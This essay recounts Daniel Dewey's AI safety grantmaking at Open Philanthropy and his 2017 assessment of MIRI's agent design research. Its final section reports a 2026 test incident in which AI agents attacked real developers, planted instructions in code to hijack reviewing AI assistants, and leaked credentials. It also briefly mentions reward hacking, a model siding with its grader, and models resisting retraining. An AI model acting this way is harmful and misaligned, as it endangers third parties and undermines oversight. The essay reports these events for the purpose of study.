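Dewey planned to address both kinds of risk through field-building, which means increasing the number and quality of people who work on a problem. He thought good outcomes were much more likely if professionals had worked on the problem for years and criticised each other's ideas than if transformative AI arrived by surprise and hardly anyone had spent a career thinking about it.

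He also had a practical reason. A funder can track how a field grows, but nobody can rerun the long-term future to learn which grants improved it. Dewey admitted that growth might be the wrong goal, but said it at least gave Open Philanthropy something to measure.

A measure of this kind can lead to the problem Dewey described in his 2014 paper on rewards. If a funder pays for work labelled "AI safety", researchers can apply the label to work they had already planned. Open Philanthropy became more worried about this after reviewing the 2015 call. The Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Dewey judged that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to fund another nine directly. He had little confidence in these judgements, because he had not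 studied the projects in depth.

Dewey got to know professors and students by talking with them before settling on a project. He sometimes paid a professor a small planning grant to free up time for these conversations.

Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) contains his clearest statement of the strategy. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks in depth. He thought the research also had to be among the most promising available, because attractive but unpromising work would not build a useful field.

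Dewey was planning for the possibility that AI would come soon, but fields take decades to grow. He replied to this objection that PhD students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills, so recruiting them was among the fastest ways to get experts. He also thought that if AI systems had deep flaws, some would probably show up in early, weaker systems, where researchers thinking about alignment would be more likely to notice them and respond well. He conceded that some failures might appear only in very powerful systems.

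Someone in the audience asked about slowing AI down instead. Dewey doubted that Open Philanthropy had any good way to do it, given how much money was going into speeding it up. He also thought that much safety research has to be done on fairly capable systems.

Dewey said that having built the field would still be a good result if alignment turned out to be easier than expected. This treats unnecessary effort as the main downside of being wrong. It leaves out the possibility that a funder draws talented people towards the wrong problems, which critics of the OpenAI grant feared.

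The plan was much less developed for strategic risks. Alignment research could draw on university machine learning departments, but Dewey knew of no academic field whose members understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning together. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy did not know how to build one. It supported the Future of Humanity Institute, talked to governments and think tanks, and made a few experimental grants. Dewey was the investigator for a grant of $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts for work on strategic questions, according to the grant description reproduced on the Longterm Wiki.

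### The technical grants

At Open Philanthropy, an investigator examined a possible grant and recommended it, and Karnofsky and his colleague Cari Tuna then had to approve it. Dewey was the investigator for several technical grants.

The largest of these grants to a single professor's group, described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* (2017), was $1,337,600 over four years for Percy Liang. Good Ventures, the foundation that funded much of Open Philanthropy's giving, says in its own *Stanford University* (2017) that the grant paid for work by Liang and three graduate students. Liang had first received a $25,000 planning grant. Open Philanthropy hoped the larger grant would help establish AI safety as a field. Liang's early topics included defending machine learning systems against deliberate attacks.

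Open Philanthropy later gave the University of California, Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years so that Jacob Steinhardt could fund students to work on robustness, value learning and ways of combining people's preferences. It also gave Stanford $100,000 for research on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy valued this work because it tests how models behave in the worst case.

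Dewey also investigated two grants connected with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell leads. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs. It also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with the centre.

The PhD fellowship was the most direct form of field-building. Dewey announced the plan in his 2017 talk, saying he expected many of the best ideas to come from students who started on these problems early. Fellows could choose their own research and met once or twice a year. The 2019 class cost about $2.3 million for eight students, and the 2020 class about the same for ten. For the 2021 class, with Dewey as investigator, Open Philanthropy received 397 applications and set aside about $1 million over five years. One of the fellows, Tan Zhi-Xuan,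 studied how to infer people's goals from their behaviour while allowing for the limits of human reasoning, a difficulty Christiano had raised about inverse reinforcement learning.

Other large grants are better attributed to Open Philanthropy as a whole. Karnofsky (2017) reported in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* about $11 million in AI grants for 2016, roughly half of which went to CHAI. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms received $2.4 million, the Future of Humanity Institute about $2 million and MIRI $500,000. Open Philanthropy (2016) argued that an academic centre such as CHAI would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and work on it. Beckstead was the investigator when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI with almost $12 million over five years.

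### OpenAI and the advisers

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Dewey called the grant unusual because Open Philanthropy would work actively with OpenAI as well as fund what it was already doing.

He denied that it was a vote for publishing AI research openly. He believed OpenAI treated openness as a good starting point but would hold back anything it expected to do terrible harm. He said openness looks better to people who fear that a small group will gain too much power, while those who fear that one hostile actor could do immense damage see more merit in secrecy. He wanted researchers to study particular scenarios in detail before anyone picked a side. OpenAI now keeps its strongest models closed, so he was right that it had no fixed commitment to openness.

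Benjamin Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described the payment to OpenAI as Open Philanthropy's largest ever and as the price of a board seat. He suspected that OpenAI and DeepMind were mostly not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. If so, he argued, presenting their work as a route to safe superintelligence would divert attention and money from groups such as MIRI that were working on those problems.

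Wei Dai, a regular participant in online alignment debates, raised a different objection in the comments under Dewey's assessment of MIRI. Open Philanthropy had consulted four technical advisers about its 2016 grant to MIRI: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. All four had a machine learning background or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment. Dai saw no sign that Open Philanthropy had sought similarly sceptical advisers before funding OpenAI, and two of the four, Christiano and Amodei, worked there. He thought this looked bad for an organisation trying to avoid blind spots and bias.

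Another commenter, who said they were not speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that they were critical of deep learning, OpenAI's chosen approach, but still thought the grant was a good idea. They could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. The commenter agreed that the public write-up of the OpenAI grant reflected poorly on Open Philanthropy, but doubted that Open Philanthropy needed advisers from MIRI's school of thought, and pointed out that it regularly consulted MIRI's staff. In reply, Dai listed people who knew MIRI's work but were not on its staff at the time of the grant, including Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski.

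Christiano's history is good evidence that the advisers understood MIRI. The complaint about OpenAI is harder to answer, because an employee has an interest in his employer's funding, however good his technical judgement is. Dewey also relied heavily on the advisers' views, calling their assessment probably his most important single piece of evidence on how AI researchers saw MIRI's agent design work.

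Part of the trouble was the field's small size. Amodei had also served on the panel that judged the 2015 proposals, and Steinhardt later received the Berkeley grant. In the same discussion, Dewey told a prospective donor that CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute would benefit from having funders besides Open Philanthropy.

### How the funding has changed

In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen look back on the early programme from inside the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving. They recall that nobody knew which interventions would help, so the organisation funded academic research, new institutions and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom. It deliberately supported people who disagreed with each other. They write that the forecast of at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 felt very bold in 2016, and that some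 of their early views now look conservative.

Researchers can now study some of the predicted problems in existing models, including reward hacking and attempts to avoid retraining. Berger and Oehlsen sort their current grants into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility covers tests of what models can do and forecasts of where AI is heading. Safeguards include safety standards, policy and technical methods for controlling models. Capacity is largely the same kind of field-building as in Dewey's time, and Berger and Oehlsen still describe a severe shortage of talent. Policy work has grown a good deal since 2017, when Dewey could not say where its experts would come from.

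One recent call for technical proposals offered $40 million, more than three times what the organisation gave to all its AI work in 2016. The programme has made over 240 grants totalling more than $370 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

For a time, though, a shortage of staff held back the technical grants. Peter Favaloro, who worked on them, wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people able to make such grants and had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Dewey had noticed in 2017 that technical safety grants usually took a lot of staff time. His long conversations with each professor would have added to that time.

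### Independent work

Open Philanthropy gave Dewey $175,000 in May 2021, with Beckstead, his former colleague, as investigator. Dewey planned to summarise existing alignment research and look into projects that might be worth doing, so that junior researchers could see how to contribute. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave him another $175,000 to continue working on a website explaining how AI poses a global risk and on proposals for safety experiments. These plans come from the grant descriptions, which mention no finished report or website.

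Most of Dewey's comments on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, are short notes of thanks or requests for detail. In one, he argued at greater length about what the developers of a well-behaved, human-level AI should do if a dangerous one might appear elsewhere. He suggested they could prepare to save something if war broke out between the two AIs. They might build a defensible bunker, plan how to mobilise whatever resources they legitimately controlled, or get ready to launch self-replicating space probes. Their AI could meanwhile build a secret technological lead.

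His 2015 strategies were meant to end the period of risk before a catastrophe. This one would not prevent a huge war, and might save only part of the long-term future. Dewey offered it as a back-up plan that deserved more consideration, and said he did not necessarily endorse it without further thought.

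## The 2017 assessment of MIRI's agent design research, and how it has held up

In July 2017 Dewey published an assessment of MIRI's most theoretical research, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which aims at a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and make decisions. Dewey had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda. He gave his conclusions as rough probabilities, so later readers can compare them with what happened.

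### Four problems in agent design

Dewey's examples of HRAD research fall under four topics. The first is epistemology, which concerns how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Standard theories of ideal prediction, including the one behind AIXI, place the predictor outside the world it observes, but a real machine is part of that world. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask which worlds such a machine should consider possible and how it should weigh them.

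Decision theory covers situations where the world contains copies of the agent, or others who can predict it. The agent's choice is then linked to what they do, even if it has no causal effect on them. A good theory should also keep others from profiting by threatening the agent that uses it.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but take too long to work out. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, gives the example of a distant digit of π. A sensible reasoner who has not computed the digit should think it as likely to be 3 as 5. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every provable statement probability 1 and every refutable statement probability 0.

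The last topic, Vingean reflection, is the problem of how an agent can trust a more capable successor whose behaviour it cannot simulate. One approach is to prove that the successor reasons soundly, but Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency. In a 2015 paper, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a partial workaround. Their system starts from strong assumptions and can prove the soundness of a successor with slightly weaker ones. That successor can do the same for the next, for any fixed number of generations.

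### The case for the work

Dewey understood MIRI's leaders to believe that advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe without significant progress on many of these problems. He had trouble getting a clear argument for this from them, so he and Karnofsky wrote their own version. It begins with the claim that people will be unable to intervene in some AI systems once those systems are capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfactory account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they need the account first. The argument does not depend on any particular failure that HRAD would prevent. Dewey compared it to the case for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

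Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment to explain why MIRI did not want to rely on testing. A program that imitated evolution had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They use chess as an example of the understanding MIRI wanted. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the ideal can judge the shortcuts a practical program takes.

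Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied in the comments on *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He thought Dewey's summary was decent but reworded the step about small mistakes to mean early design choices that look minor but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared these to a decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws decades later. He thought a flawed project was more likely to fail to build advanced AI at all, or to produce a system that the team could see was misaligned but couldn't fix in a reasonable time, than to end in catastrophe.

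Dewey asked which foreseeable failures HRAD would address. Soares answered that the research problems usually did not match failures in a simple way. For example, a better understanding of how agents reason about actions they do not take might help with deception, unstable goals and several other failures. It is hard to say what evidence would count against a benefit this general.

In 2022 Issa Rice and David Manheim sorted the arguments for HRAD into four types. HRAD might be useful incidentally, make researchers less confused, yield a precise specification for a safe AI, or help people predict what AI systems will do. They noted that these arguments partly conflict over how AI becomes dangerous. Soares's reply is mostly about reducing confusion. Dewey's main objection, that HRAD will not describe real systems, counts more against the arguments from specification and prediction.

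### Dewey's probabilities

Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He found existing theories such as AIXI unsatisfactory and thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they lacked a description of how it worked that made them confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI systems | about 25% |
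| Mature HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI, if they did little other alignment research | about 20% |
| The same, if they also did a reasonable amount of other alignment research | about 10% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising than HRAD | about 75% |

The first three figures form a chain. If HRAD can help only where it applies, the step from 25 to 20 per cent implies it would help in four out of five such cases. The step from 20 to 10 implies that other research would make it unnecessary half the time. Dewey did not state these intermediate figures, and he put question marks after the 25 and the 75. The 75 per cent is not part of the chain, since multiplying 20 per cent by the remaining 25 per cent would give 5, not 10. Another approach can be more promising than HRAD and still leave gaps for HRAD to fill.

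Dewey went no higher than 25 per cent mainly because he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness. He also thought that practical approximations might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Much of the 25 per cent he did give came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017.

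In the comments, Dewey suggested testing HRAD on existing systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo has to judge positions without searching every continuation, which is a form of logical uncertainty, and he thought HRAD might show how such a program could fail. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo, another superhuman Go program, but they did so by training an opponent to beat it, not by using HRAD.

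### What the reviewers thought

Dewey lowered his figure to 20 per cent partly because HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers. His best evidence was a review that Open Philanthropy had organised in 2016. MIRI chose five of its recent papers or results, favouring work by newer staff as Open Philanthropy had asked. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflection. The reviewers were Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on logical induction, so only Dewey and Paul Christiano reviewed it.

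The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program. One of the advisers was also impressed, but expected real AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, which would make the problem irrelevant.

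MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not its research was going well. If so, the review is weak evidence about the quality of the work. Soares agreed that two of the papers were not compelling on their own. One gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from statistical patterns. The obvious ways to do these two things conflicted, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

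Dewey considered whether MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual writing style could explain the lack of interest. He believed something similar had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory although he was fairly sure it was a major advance. He thought HRAD was different because the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, and because AI researchers had shown much more interest in other MIRI topics, such as keeping AI systems open to correction. His inference is reasonable, but it relies heavily on advisers whose shared machine learning outlook Wei Dai questioned.

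Soares did not expect people, by default, to have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He suspected that he and the advisers differed instead over how hard alignment would be without that understanding, and over whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The second difference bears on the 25 per cent, because Dewey was estimating whether HRAD would fit the systems that were built, while Soares hoped to influence which systems those would be.

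Dewey still took MIRI's confidence seriously. Its staff had written about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when few others did, and he thought 1 per cent was too low an estimate of the chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

### Learning to reason from humans

Dewey's preferred approach drew heavily on Christiano's writing. In most machine learning, a system is trained to produce some result and learns how to make decisions as a by-product. Dewey wanted developers to train the reasoning itself, so that each step matched a human demonstration or won human approval. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people endorsed. He combined this with the caution he also called for in his 2017 talk, and added that a system should check with people when it is unsure.

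He did not think such a system would need a perfect model of human judgement, and he quoted Christiano's argument for this. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of being killed. Even a rough model would lead it to ask its user what to do and to avoid manipulating the answer, which would let people correct the remaining errors. Christiano described the right behaviour as surrounded by "a massive crater of 'good enough' behaviors".

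Dai worried that the approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. Christiano agreed that this was a concern, but said his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, with some already in code. He also expected MIRI to run into many of the same problems later. For example, its idealised predictors could fail in unfamiliar conditions, much as machine learning systems do.

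Dewey answered that the case for Christiano's approach was more solid and easier to follow, even though only Christiano was making it. Dai suspected that it was easy to follow because nobody had yet forced Christiano to complicate it. Dai's suspicion is a fair reason for caution about the 75 per cent figure, which Dewey himself said rested on loose arguments and little research.

Dai also asked about competition. If a human overseer forbids an AI to use a powerful but dangerous technique, a rival whose overseer doesn't care about safety can use it and pull ahead. Dai thought HRAD might at least help steer the field away from opaque systems, so that safe designs would not have to match what those systems could do. Christiano preferred to make safe systems competitive, but said his approach did not strictly require it, and that a fair comparison should hold both approaches to the same goal.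 Another commenter expected large trade-offs between safety and performance to persist under either approach.

A related objection was that human approval would limit an AI to human ability. Christiano proposed training AIs in stages. A person would spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds, then that AI would spend an hour on a harder task and train its successor. A critic in the thread replied that errors could compound from one stage to the next.

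Another commenter argued that a sudden takeoff would favour HRAD, because developers would have only one chance to get the fundamentals right. Dewey disagreed. He thought trying to solve everything formally in advance might add risk, and he preferred systems that people could correct.

### What Open Philanthropy paid

Dewey weighed three practical considerations in his funding advice. HRAD did less to build the field than other safety research, because few AI researchers supported it. But other funders were likely to neglect it, and MIRI could use new money immediately, while other technical grants took a lot of staff time. He was enthusiastic about funding some HRAD work, enough to find out whether it mattered more than it seemed to. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

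This was close to the position Open Philanthropy had taken in 2016, when it gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for giving the grant included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work on the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

In October 2017, three months after Dewey's post, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times its previous annual support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) mainly credits a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall, but now had stronger reason to think the research might prove extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in AI safety,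 so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

MIRI grew with Open Philanthropy's money despite Dewey's ambivalence. A committee set the size of later grants by combining its members' judgements, and in 2020 it awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received. Including money still due from a 2019 grant, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60 per cent of its budget.

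### How the forecast compares with events

Dewey's doubts about applicability look right so far. Developers train the leading models on enormous amounts of human writing, then on human judgements and automatically graded tasks. None builds its models on HRAD's theories. MIRI also changed course, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But Soares had not expected HRAD to describe the first advanced systems by default either, so this evidence does not settle how hard alignment is without HRAD.

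In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that Open Philanthropy made a serious mistake, and he criticises Dewey by name for relying on the research taste of people who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously. He calculates that MIRI received less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2017, and argues that such choices shaped what people now count as alignment research. Ngo works on agent foundations, which is MIRI's broader theoretical programme, and considers it the only part of the field that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding.

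His criticism of Dewey is only partly fair. Dewey did count HRAD's unpopularity against it, but he also had technical reasons for doubt, and the advisers he relied on most took the risks seriously. Agent foundations researchers also disagree about how relevant their field is. One commenter on Ngo's essay, who contributed an early result, considers the field enjoyable mathematics and philosophy with little connection to aligning the AI companies are now building.

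Dewey's preferred approach has a mixed record. Human feedback became standard, but Dewey had wanted people to approve the model's reasoning, and automatic grading often rewards a correct result however the model reached it. Training of this kind made OpenAI's o3 more inclined to side with its grader. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) is more favourable, holding that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not enough to match the higher stakes.

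### Knowing what people want and acting on it

An incident in July 2026 bears on Christiano's claim that a rough grasp of human wishes is enough. During a routine cybersecurity test at the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents acted against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model judged the website it was using to be real but treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

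According to iTnews, the model also hid instructions in a proposed code change to hijack any AI coding assistant that might review it. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent leaked its own account credentials in public so that other agents on the same test could use them.

None of this shows whether the model understood that the developers would object, so the incident does not refute Christiano. But it suggests how a rough grasp of human wishes could fail to protect anyone. A model may know that people object to attacks on strangers and still attack if it wrongly decides that the strangers are part of an exercise. Christiano had said that a bad outcome would more likely come from a flaw in the underlying framework than from a poor model of what people want. The incident shows what can happen without the caution Dewey asked for, though it does not directly test his proposal, since nobody had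 trained the model to take only steps that people approve. Anthropic found a similar lack of caution in separate incidents, in which Claude models tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and took harmful actions to complete a task.

When a commenter asked whether a powerful AI would come to understand human preferences by default, Dewey replied that it very probably would, and that "the main difficulties are motivation and reliability of learning". He explained that developers can often accept a system that learns other tasks unreliably at first, but one that learns human preferences unreliably could do much more harm.
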